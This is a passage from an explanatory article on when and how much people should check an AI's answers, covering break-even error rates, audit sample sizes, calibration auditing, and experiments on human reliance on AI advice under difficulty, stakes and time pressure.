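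Now suppose the machine is the better one and 10% of patients need a biopsy. Among 1,000 patients, the machine correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags another 90. A doctor who follows it sees one false alarm for every correct flag, so their trust falls. They never see the 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly cleared.

Once the doctor's trust in the machine is low enough, they go back to their own judgement. They perform biopsies on some patients whom the machine had cleared, and often find that it was right. Their trust then recovers until they follow the machine again, and De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

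Whether the doctor learns the truth depends on p, the share of cases that need action. Let s be the chance that the machine flags a case that needs action and u the chance that it flags one that doesn't, with subscripts B and W for the better and worse machines. Trust in a better machine keeps rising and falling if p is no higher than the value that solves

p × s_B × ln(s_B/s_W) = (1 − p) × u_B × ln(u_W/u_B)

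The left side is the average evidence for the machine from correct flags, and the right side is the average evidence against it from false alarms. The threshold for a worse machine comes from the same equation with s_W and u_W in place of the first s_B and u_B on each side. In the example, the thresholds are 33% and 65%.

| Share of cases that need action | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
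|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | The doctor's trust rises and falls forever | The doctor learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor learns the truth |
| Above 65% | The doctor learns the truth | The doctor may become certain that the machine is better |

The doctor can come to trust a worse machine when most cases need action, because even a poor machine's flags are then usually correct and the doctor doesn't see the many cases it missed.

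These failures don't require any prejudice against machines. ESMT Berlin's press release about the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), says the same of "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override algorithms that would do better. But prejudice makes the failures worse. If 10% of patients need a biopsy and the doctor in the example gives each of the machine's mistakes more than about twice the weight it deserves, the doctor ends up certain that the better machine is worse.

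De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that the doctor learns how reliable the machine is if the doctor finds out the right answer in every case. Another solution is to make full use of the cases with no follow-up. For example, how often the machine disagrees with the doctor is informative even when nobody learns which of them was right.

The results are mathematical, and the model has no option to check without acting, which someone using an AI often has. A recruiter could give a second interview to a random sample of the applicants the AI rejected. If they follow up one in ten, each of those results has to count ten times as much as a result from a recommended applicant, or recommended applicants will still be overrepresented in the evidence.

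### How many clean audits are enough

A person who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. The rule of thumb given earlier, three divided by that rate, comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q)

which is about 3/q when q is small. After that many clean audits, an error rate of q or higher would have produced so clean a record at most 5% of the time, so the person can be 95% confident that the rate is lower.

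For the new tool, with its break-even rate of 5.1%, the person needs 58 audits without an error. If one error turns up, they need 92 audits in total to reach the same confidence. They can't start again after each error and wait for 58 correct answers in a row, because any tool that is sometimes right will eventually produce such a run by luck.

The audits also have to find the errors. If they detect only 70% of them, the number needed rises from 58 to 83.

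A tool that errs on 1% of answers, well below break-even, still has a 44% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 58 answers. The test also requires far more checks than the earlier plan of 20, because it doesn't account for what the person already believed about the tool or how long they will use it. It suits someone who has to justify the decision to stop checking to people who may not share their starting beliefs. Someone who only wants to save time can often stop earlier.

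A high score on a public benchmark can't replace these audits. Lijo stresses that the audited drafts must come from the kind of task in question, because the decision depends on the AI's error rate on that kind of task.

### Auditing confidence when errors are rare

Someone who uses the AI's confidence scores to choose which answers to check has to know whether those scores are accurate, and finding out takes many more audits. *The Verification Tax* proves how many audits any method needs.

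The proofs show that when an AI's error rate is q, nobody can reliably detect an average gap as large as q between its confidence and its accuracy by auditing far fewer than 1/q answers. At an error rate of 1%, 1/q is 100 answers. A smaller sample will often contain no errors, which leaves little to compare the AI's confidence with.

Measuring the gap is harder than detecting it. To measure it to within δ, an auditor needs a number of answers proportional to

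Mq/δ³

where M describes how sharply the gap can change between nearby confidence levels. As the AI improves, the auditor also has to measure more finely, because a gap of two points matters little at an error rate of 20% but a great deal at 1%. Suppose M is 1 and the auditor wants δ to be half the error rate. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives 800 answers at an error rate of 10% and 80,000 at 1%. By comparison, showing that the error rate itself is below those levels takes about 30 and 300 clean audits.

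On real tests, too, differences in calibration are harder to detect than differences in accuracy. For a model that got about 16% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, a difference in accuracy would have to be at least 0.6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and a difference in calibration at least 2.8 points.

The auditor can check fewer answers by choosing which confidence levels to sample. The number needed is then proportional to q/δ², which gives 40 and 400 in the same example. This approach requires a large supply of answers at different confidence levels, and the constant factors could change the comparison in practice.

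All these limits describe the worst case, so an AI's confidence can still be useful. On MMLU, the models were more often right when they were more confident, but their confidence gave little indication of how far off that confidence was.

### Why an update restarts the count

The 3/q rule assumes that past and future answers have the same error rate, but a new model version or a new kind of task can change that rate. For example, suppose 58 audits of a tool find no errors, and an update then raises its error rate from 1% to 10%. If the next 20 audits find two errors, the combined record is two errors in 78, or 2.6%, which still looks better than the break-even rate. The 20 new audits alone suggest a rate of 10%.

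*The Verification Tax* contains a similar result for calibration. A monitor trained on one set of tasks can't detect poor calibration on another without some checked answers from the new set. When a model is updated, an old audit remains useful only if the model's calibration changed by less than the error the auditor can tolerate. The auditor usually can't know that without checking some of the new version's answers.

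An audit can also become outdated without any announced update to the AI. If the gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy might drift by one percentage point a month, an audit that has to stay accurate to within two points lasts two months. These numbers are illustrative, because *The Verification Tax* doesn't measure how fast real systems drift.

A tool's record from before an update can still inform the starting guess about the new version. If past updates have rarely made the tool worse, its user might put the chance of a 10% error rate at 5% instead of 30%, and would then need fewer checks to justify stopping. But that guess is about the effect of updates, so a long record from the old version doesn't make it more certain.

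### How people learn from successes and failures

The calculations so far count every error equally, but people tend to give some errors much more weight than others, depending on how hard the task would be for a person.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) used 414 multiple-choice problems from school maths tests. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it, so solving a problem that people found hard was no better evidence of its ability than solving one they found easy.

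In one experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, saw how it did on a different problem, and then revised their prediction. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, although the link was about half as strong as in predictions about people. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

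This way of learning can lead people to use AI for the wrong tasks even after many examples. In a second experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to the AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so it was best to use the AI only for hard problems. Participants saw the result only for the one they chose, so what they learned depended on their choices, much as it does for the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model.

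Dreyfuss and Raux showed half the participants an AI with a name and a human-like way of typing out its answers. At the end, 34% of these participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% found the best policy. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as an impersonal "black box", 15% chose it for both kinds and 73% found the best policy. Some people seem to have concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must be good at easy ones too, especially when it seemed human.

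People can also become too sceptical. In a field experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but the ones shown in the experiment were all equally useless. Some were misunderstandings that a person might make, and others were stranger. For example, a reply to a question about which car seat to buy might explain where to install it, or it might give advice on baby food. The stranger mistakes reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones.

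ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may find different problems hard, so the experiments are better evidence about how people learn than about what AI can do. They suggest that anyone estimating an error rate should record the errors in a random sample, separately for easy and hard tasks, instead of relying on an impression. A bizarre mistake should count for more only if it would do more damage or if similar mistakes are likely to follow.

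### Whether checking also teaches the checker

Another possible long-term benefit of checking is that it keeps people able to judge answers without AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this for people who use an AI to decide whether evidence supports a claim. The paper contains a theory, simulations and a plan for an experiment, but no data from people.

In the model, people combine what they have heard about an AI with what they have seen:

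perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct answers seen) / (κ + all answers seen)

κ is the number of answers that the stated reliability counts for. If people are told that an AI is 90% reliable and κ is 20, they start as if they had already seen 18 correct answers out of 20. After 30 correct answers in a row, their estimate rises to (18 + 30)/50, or 96%. As their estimate rises, they become less likely to check. They check more if checking is easy or if they trust their own judgement more.

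The theory predicts that people who expect an AI to make mistakes will check it more, and will therefore be better at judging new claims on their own later, even if the AI never made a mistake. This advantage should disappear when the task requires checking the evidence. The proposed experiment would test both predictions by varying what people hear about the AI and whether the task requires a check.

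Some related evidence makes the idea plausible. Trattner cites an experiment in which high-school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse on an exam taken without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. But the experiment didn't measure checking, so it can't show that checking would have helped.

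In Trattner's setting, people receive a correct explanation after every claim, so they learn whether the AI was right even when they didn't check. Most work provides no such feedback. Without it, the formula's counts of answers seen grow only when the person checks. Someone who stops checking at an estimate of 96% will keep that estimate, however the AI's reliability changes afterwards.

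## How difficulty, checking cost and stakes change what people do

People may not follow the break-even rule for when they should check an AI's answer. If they follow something like it, they should accept more wrong answers when checking takes a lot of effort, and fewer when an easier check is available or more is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five online experiments with 731 people, and most of them held.

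### Checking an AI's route through a maze

Participants had to work out which of a maze's four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions accepted, would have been 25% if participants had guessed at random.

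1. The first experiment (340 people) varied the size of the maze: 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. A route to a wrong exit always went through a wall, so tracing it would expose the error.
2. The second (170 more people) replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which are slower to follow.
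3. The third (31 more people) made errors easier to see. The highlighted route either stopped at the wall or turned blue there.
4. The fourth (114 people) paid a bonus of 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.
5. The fifth (76 people) measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation.

The table shows the predictions about overreliance from the first, second and fourth experiments. A positive difference is in the predicted direction, except in the second row, where the prediction was no difference, and the fifth, where it was a link with personality.

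| Prediction | Estimated difference (95% interval) | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Without a route, overreliance is higher in medium mazes than in easy ones | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | Yes |
| In easy mazes, a highlighted route makes no difference | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | Yes |
| In medium mazes, a highlighted route reduces overreliance | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | No |
| In hard mazes, a highlighted route reduces overreliance | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | Yes |
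| In hard mazes, the route's effect depends on how much people like effortful thinking | 0.35 (−0.76 to 1.49) | No |
| In medium mazes, a highlighted route works better than written directions | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | Yes |
| In hard mazes, a highlighted route works better than written directions | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | Yes |
| In hard mazes, a higher bonus reduces overreliance | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | Yes |
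| In hard mazes with bonuses, a highlighted route reduces overreliance | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | Yes |

The estimates come from statistical models and appear to be on a log-odds scale. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were 5.7 times as high without the highlighted route as with it. A difference of that size would, for example, cut overreliance from 80% to 41%.

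The results for easy and medium mazes are less clear than the last column makes them look. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one estimated for hard mazes, so this is weak evidence that the route made no difference. The estimate for medium mazes is in the predicted direction, but its interval includes zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. The intervals for medium and hard mazes also overlap, so the data don't show that the route helped more in the hard ones.

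Written directions were hard to follow and seem not to have helped. In exploratory comparisons, overreliance was no different with them than with no explanation. When the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Because the interface had already found the error, this result shows how people behave when checking takes almost no effort.

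Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents cut the odds of overreliance by a factor of about 2.5, while the highlighted route cut them by a factor of about 12 in the same experiment. Making the check easier therefore reduced overreliance more than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The first three experiments paid no bonus for right answers, so a participant who cared only about money would have accepted every suggestion. Participants who checked must have had other reasons for wanting to be right.

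In the fifth experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving one with an explanation too. The lower offer started at 50 credits and moved up or down after each choice to measure how much pay the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits (just under two cents) more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

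People paid more for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, but it had no clear effect on overreliance in either. Paying for this explanation therefore doesn't show that people used it to find errors. They may have paid because it made the task feel easier.

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in two studies that used questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because they saw no large effect. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched even the longer passages, so the highlighting probably saved them little work. The maze results therefore come from a task that suits the theory unusually well.

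### Why difficulty has two effects

When the only way to check an answer is to redo the task, a harder task makes checking slower. It also makes the person's own answer less likely to be right, so the check is worth less. Both effects favour accepting the AI's answer.

Suppose a right answer is worth 60 minutes and the AI is right 80% of the time. Working alone, a person takes two minutes on an easy maze and is right 98% of the time, but takes 15 minutes on a hard maze and is right 75% of the time. Tracing the AI's highlighted route takes one minute in the easy maze and three in the hard one, and shows for certain whether it is right.

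| Strategy | Average value after time spent, easy maze (minutes) | Hard maze (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the suggestion | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Solve the maze alone | 56.8 | 30.0 |
| Trace the route, then solve the maze if the route is wrong | 58.4 | 51.0 |

In the easy maze, solving the maze is better than accepting the AI's suggestion, so the person catches the AI's errors even without a route. In the hard maze, they should trace the route if they can see it and accept the suggestion if they can't. The hard maze takes longer to solve and the person is right less often, and either effect alone would make accepting better than solving. Solving would be worth 43.8 minutes if the hard maze took 15 minutes but the person was still right 98% of the time, and 43 minutes if it took two minutes but they were right only 75% of the time.

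The same numbers explain the results for written directions and bonuses. In the hard maze, tracing a route is worthwhile only if it takes less than six minutes, so written directions may not be worth following if they are slow to trace. If a bonus made a right answer worth 120 minutes instead of 60, the limit would rise to 15 minutes.

They also suggest why the results for the medium mazes were unclear. People differ in speed and skill, so some would solve a medium maze themselves and others would accept the AI's suggestion. Showing a route changes overreliance only in the second group.

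### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply this reasoning to AI explanations in general. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. An explanation can do this without describing how the AI reached the answer, and an accurate description of the AI's reasoning may not help.

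A useful explanation is like the solution to a mathematical puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, colouring a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take an extremely long time, but checking a finished colouring is quick because it only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, a highlighted route through a maze is easier to check than to find.

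Highlighting source text can make an AI's answer quick to check, but for some questions it doesn't help. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If it says a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may end by calling the film terrible.

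Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. They looked for cases where people and AI together did better than either alone:

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Results | Team beat both the person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, teams also beat both the person alone and the AI alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and one of the five successes is the maze study itself.

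An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its explanations let people check its answers perfectly. In one example, an AI picks the right one of 1,000 image categories only 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, and chooses for themselves when it is wrong, they are right 82% of the time.

Many explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If an AI says a maze has a way out and shows a route, a person can confirm the answer by checking that the route doesn't go through a wall. If it does, the maze may still have another way out, so the person has to search for one. Fok and Weld also expect that one route would be little help if the question were which of three exits is closest, because the person would have to compare it with the shortest routes to the other two.

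For most of the tasks studied, some researchers think no explanation could make the AI's answer easy to check. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on things nobody can know yet. A list of the factors behind the AI's prediction may reveal an obvious mistake, but it can't confirm the prediction is right. The list can also mislead people, because the AI may have plausible reasons for a wrong prediction or bad reasons for a correct one.

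### Harder questions and heavier reliance

Researchers studied how difficulty affects advice-taking before people had language models to ask. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had about 1,500 participants estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds. Participants guessed, saw some advice and guessed again. The advice was labelled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

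Bogert and colleagues measured the weight people gave to the advice:

weight on advice = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 400 and ends at 300 has given it a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, where the advice was always correct, people gave advice more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones, by about 0.13 for the crowd's advice and about 0.17 for the algorithm's. In the second experiment, where each person saw both labels, people gave the two sources about equal weight on easy pictures and preferred the algorithm only on hard ones. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found no such effect, or the opposite.

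*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006), by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, reported that people give advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. This often-cited result now looks doubtful. In a 2024 statement on the paper's Many Co-Authors page, which records who handled the data, Moore wrote that he believed Gino had collected and analysed it. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results, and that he was unsure whether the claims were true.

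Relying more on advice for hard questions makes sense if the advice is as accurate for them as for easy ones. The advice was equally accurate for both in the first two crowd experiments, and the maze AI was right 80% of the time on hard mazes too. In practice, an AI may make more mistakes on harder questions, and people would then rely on it more when it is less accurate.

The third crowd experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because people relied more on advice when the task was hard and were also worse at telling whether it was good. Half of the advice was correct and half was 100% too high. Overall, people gave the bad advice less weight, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. But this gap was about 0.15 smaller on hard pictures than on easy ones, which removed most or all of it.

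### Relying on a language model that is usually wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested what happens when the AI is worse than the person. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right, so the experiments show how people treat bad advice but don't measure how often AI gives it.

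In the fourth experiment, half of the participants could ask the AI about any question they chose. Some participants also had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for answering "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues reminded them of these stakes before every question.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
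|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Questions on which people asked the AI (out of 6) | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

The stakes changed behaviour in the direction the cost-benefit models predict. People asked the AI less often, admitted ignorance more often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time, but by these figures they lost about 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost no more than 3 cents.

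Over-trust may explain much of this. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people who could ask the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, although only 17% of their answers were right. If those ratings are probabilities, people would have expected to gain by answering, because answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Higher stakes can't correct a false belief about the AI unless they lead people to test it.

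People without AI guessed more often than the payments justified, even by their own estimates, so over-trust doesn't explain everything. They rated their confidence at only 38 on average, yet answered 79% of the questions.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how strongly people respond to errors. Its 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new task that would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

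| Failures seen | Average bid (cents) | Expected reward at that failure rate (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 | 45 |
| 3 in 10 | 24 | 35 |
| 5 in 10 | 21 | 25 |

Bids fell as failures rose, but by only 6 cents where the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Some of this caution in adjusting bids is reasonable, because ten examples are weak evidence and participants had to write the prompts themselves. Still, the result suggests that people adjust their reliance less than a simple calculation would justify.

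Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This contrasts with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people lose more confidence in an AI when it fails at something easy. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, so beliefs may change without much effect on what people will pay.

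People who choose to ask an AI for help may be especially unlikely to check its answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who asked for advice copied twice as many responses word for word as those who received it automatically. Few verified the responses, which left out a key piece of information. People who worked without advice gave less detailed answers but were more likely to include that information. The extra copying fits the cost-benefit account if people ask for help mainly when doing the work themselves seems like a lot of effort, but the two advice groups came from separate studies and may have differed in other ways.

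### When people care how they look

The models so far include time, money and mistakes. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) shows that people also care what others think of how they use AI, even when those opinions don't affect their pay.

In this experiment, 220 people sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each choice they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, while their own first answers were right about 47% of the time. They won a $5 bonus if their answer for one randomly chosen image was right, so their only financial incentive was to be right.

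All participants had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half of them also knew that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

| | Ordinary call | Call that reviews AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
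| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The people facing a review kept more of their own answers, but they didn't make better first choices or spend more time deciding whether to switch. Almog estimates that the answers they kept instead of the AI's were right only about 25% of the time. This estimate is rough because Almog assumes the AI was right 85% of the time in those cases, and an AI is more likely than usual to be wrong when a person disagrees with it.

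The drop in accuracy reduced the average bonus by about 14 cents, so people gave up only a little money to avoid looking dependent on AI. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came mainly from non-white participants and white participants showed no response, but the sample is small for such a comparison.

The cost-benefit account could include embarrassment as one more cost of accepting the AI's answer, but a model with enough hidden costs can explain any behaviour after the fact. It makes a testable prediction only if someone measures the cost or deliberately changes it, as Almog did. The experiment also shows that a manager who monitors how often staff accept AI answers could make their work worse, even without rewarding or punishing them.

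### Matching effort to the stakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who often described their behaviour in cost-benefit terms. They said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. One would not use an AI's output directly for high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little depended on it. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed good.

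Some participants deliberately checked too little, and one called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had checked too little, one of them when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. These interviews can't show how well people match their checking effort to the stakes, because nobody counted the errors participants missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they could count errors. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

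Participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of this may reflect low stakes. One participant said the tasks hadn't seemed serious enough to deserve more effort.

But lack of effort wasn't the main problem. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests. The trouble was that many of their checks could not have found the defect:

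- In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40 cases, they checked something specific to the task. Five of these checks looked at the wrong risk, and 35 produced evidence of the defect.
- In five of those 35 cases, they had the evidence in front of them and didn't recognise it. In another four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

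In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Two people could therefore spend the same time checking and have very different chances of finding the error.

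Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not linked to success.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half, they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were more likely to recognise a defect, but no more likely to do extra checks (91%, compared with 92% before). The improvement may be due to practice as well as feedback.

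A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed the tests, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

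## Time pressure and anchoring on the AI's answer

The AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when short of time. This can be the right choice even if the AI and the stakes stay the same, because under a deadline each minute spent checking is needed more for other work.

### What a deadline adds to the cost of a check

Without a deadline, a ten-minute check costs ten minutes. With one, it also displaces something else the person could have done before time ran out. If the best use of a displaced minute would have saved p minutes, a check is worthwhile only when

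q(L − R) > pk

so the break-even error rate rises from k/(L − R) to pk/(L − R).

Suppose someone has 60 minutes to send ten AI answers. A perfect check takes 10 minutes per answer, so they have time to check six. They can hold back a wrong answer and repair it later, which takes another 10 minutes.

| Number of answers | Error rate | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Average loss avoided per check (minutes) | Check before the deadline? |
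|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6,000 | 119.8 | Yes, first |
| 2 | 10% | 600 | 59.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 5% | 600 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 110 | 20.0 | No |
| 2 | 3% | 600 | 17.7 | No |

Every check avoids a loss of more than 10 minutes, so with enough time the person should check all ten answers. With only an hour, they should start at the top of the table and work down, which avoids an average loss of 326 minutes. Starting with the answers most likely to be wrong would avoid only 217 minutes, less than the 241 avoided by picking six answers at random, because two of the checks would go to answers with little at stake and the answer with the most at stake would go unchecked.

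The best skipped check would have avoided a 20-minute loss for 10 minutes of work, so p is 2. For an answer with 600 minutes at stake, this doubles the break-even error rate from 1.7% to 3.4%, so the answers with a 3% error rate go out unchecked. If some checks take longer than others, the person should rank them by the loss avoided per minute.

Shortening the checks may also help. In the search model described earlier, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, ten-minute checks of the top six answers would avoid 282 minutes of loss. Spreading the hour over all ten answers, from about three minutes on the least valuable checks to twelve and a half on the most valuable, would avoid 304 minutes. Each of these checks is 3.4 minutes shorter than it would be with unlimited time, and people would miss nearly twice as many errors. Overreliance should therefore rise under time pressure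 even among people who follow the model perfectly.

### Two explanations of anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's final judgement to shift towards the first answer they see. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the number of countries, and gave higher estimates when the wheel had landed on a high number.

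An AI's answer is usually evidence, so it often makes sense for people to move their estimates towards it. The number on the wheel in the classic anchoring experiment, by contrast, was irrelevant to the question. Moving towards the AI's answer becomes a mistake when people move further than the evidence justifies.

The traditional explanation is that anchoring is a bias in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. The "resource-rational" explanation is that each further adjustment takes time and effort, so a sensible person stops when the next one isn't worth making. If that is right, people should adjust more when errors have worse consequences, and less when their time is more valuable.

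Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants could earn up to 100 points per prediction and take as long as they liked. Depending on the round, they lost points for inaccuracy, 30 points for each second they took, both, or neither. In the first experiment (24 people after exclusions), they started from their own guess. In the second (43 people), they first said whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor.

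| What cost points | Adjustment from own guess | Adjustment from a given anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The percentages show how far people moved from the anchor towards the correct answer. In both experiments, they moved further when they lost points for errors and less far when they lost points for taking time, as the resource-rational explanation predicts. Some earlier studies had suggested that incentives don't reduce anchoring when somebody else provides the anchor.

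The results show that anchoring changes with costs, but people could still be stopping too early. We can't tell from the percentages whether they are, because the bus times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%.

### Giving people more time to disagree

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people anchor less on an AI's answer when they have more time. After training, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They saw the AI's prediction from the start and couldn't move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one.

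People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore seems to have helped mainly when people knew enough to spot a mistake. This fits the resource-rational explanation, but Rastogi and colleagues didn't vary the stakes, so the study covers only half of the test.

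In a second experiment, with 479 people, seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. In those cases, people who worked without the AI for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who had the same 25 seconds but also saw its answer.

Over-trust could explain much of this gap. In training, participants learned that the AI was 85% accurate, but in the test it was right only 60% of the time. Someone who is right about 62% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 85% of the time has good reason to follow it.

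### Advice before or after a first answer

Whether time pressure increases reliance on AI may depend on whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw its advice immediately, another answered first and could then change their answers, and a third got a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice.

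Half the participants worked with two timers on the screen, one for the 20-minute session and one suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, a second-best medicine earns half a mark, and overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

| Advice | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
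|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Before answering | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After answering | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
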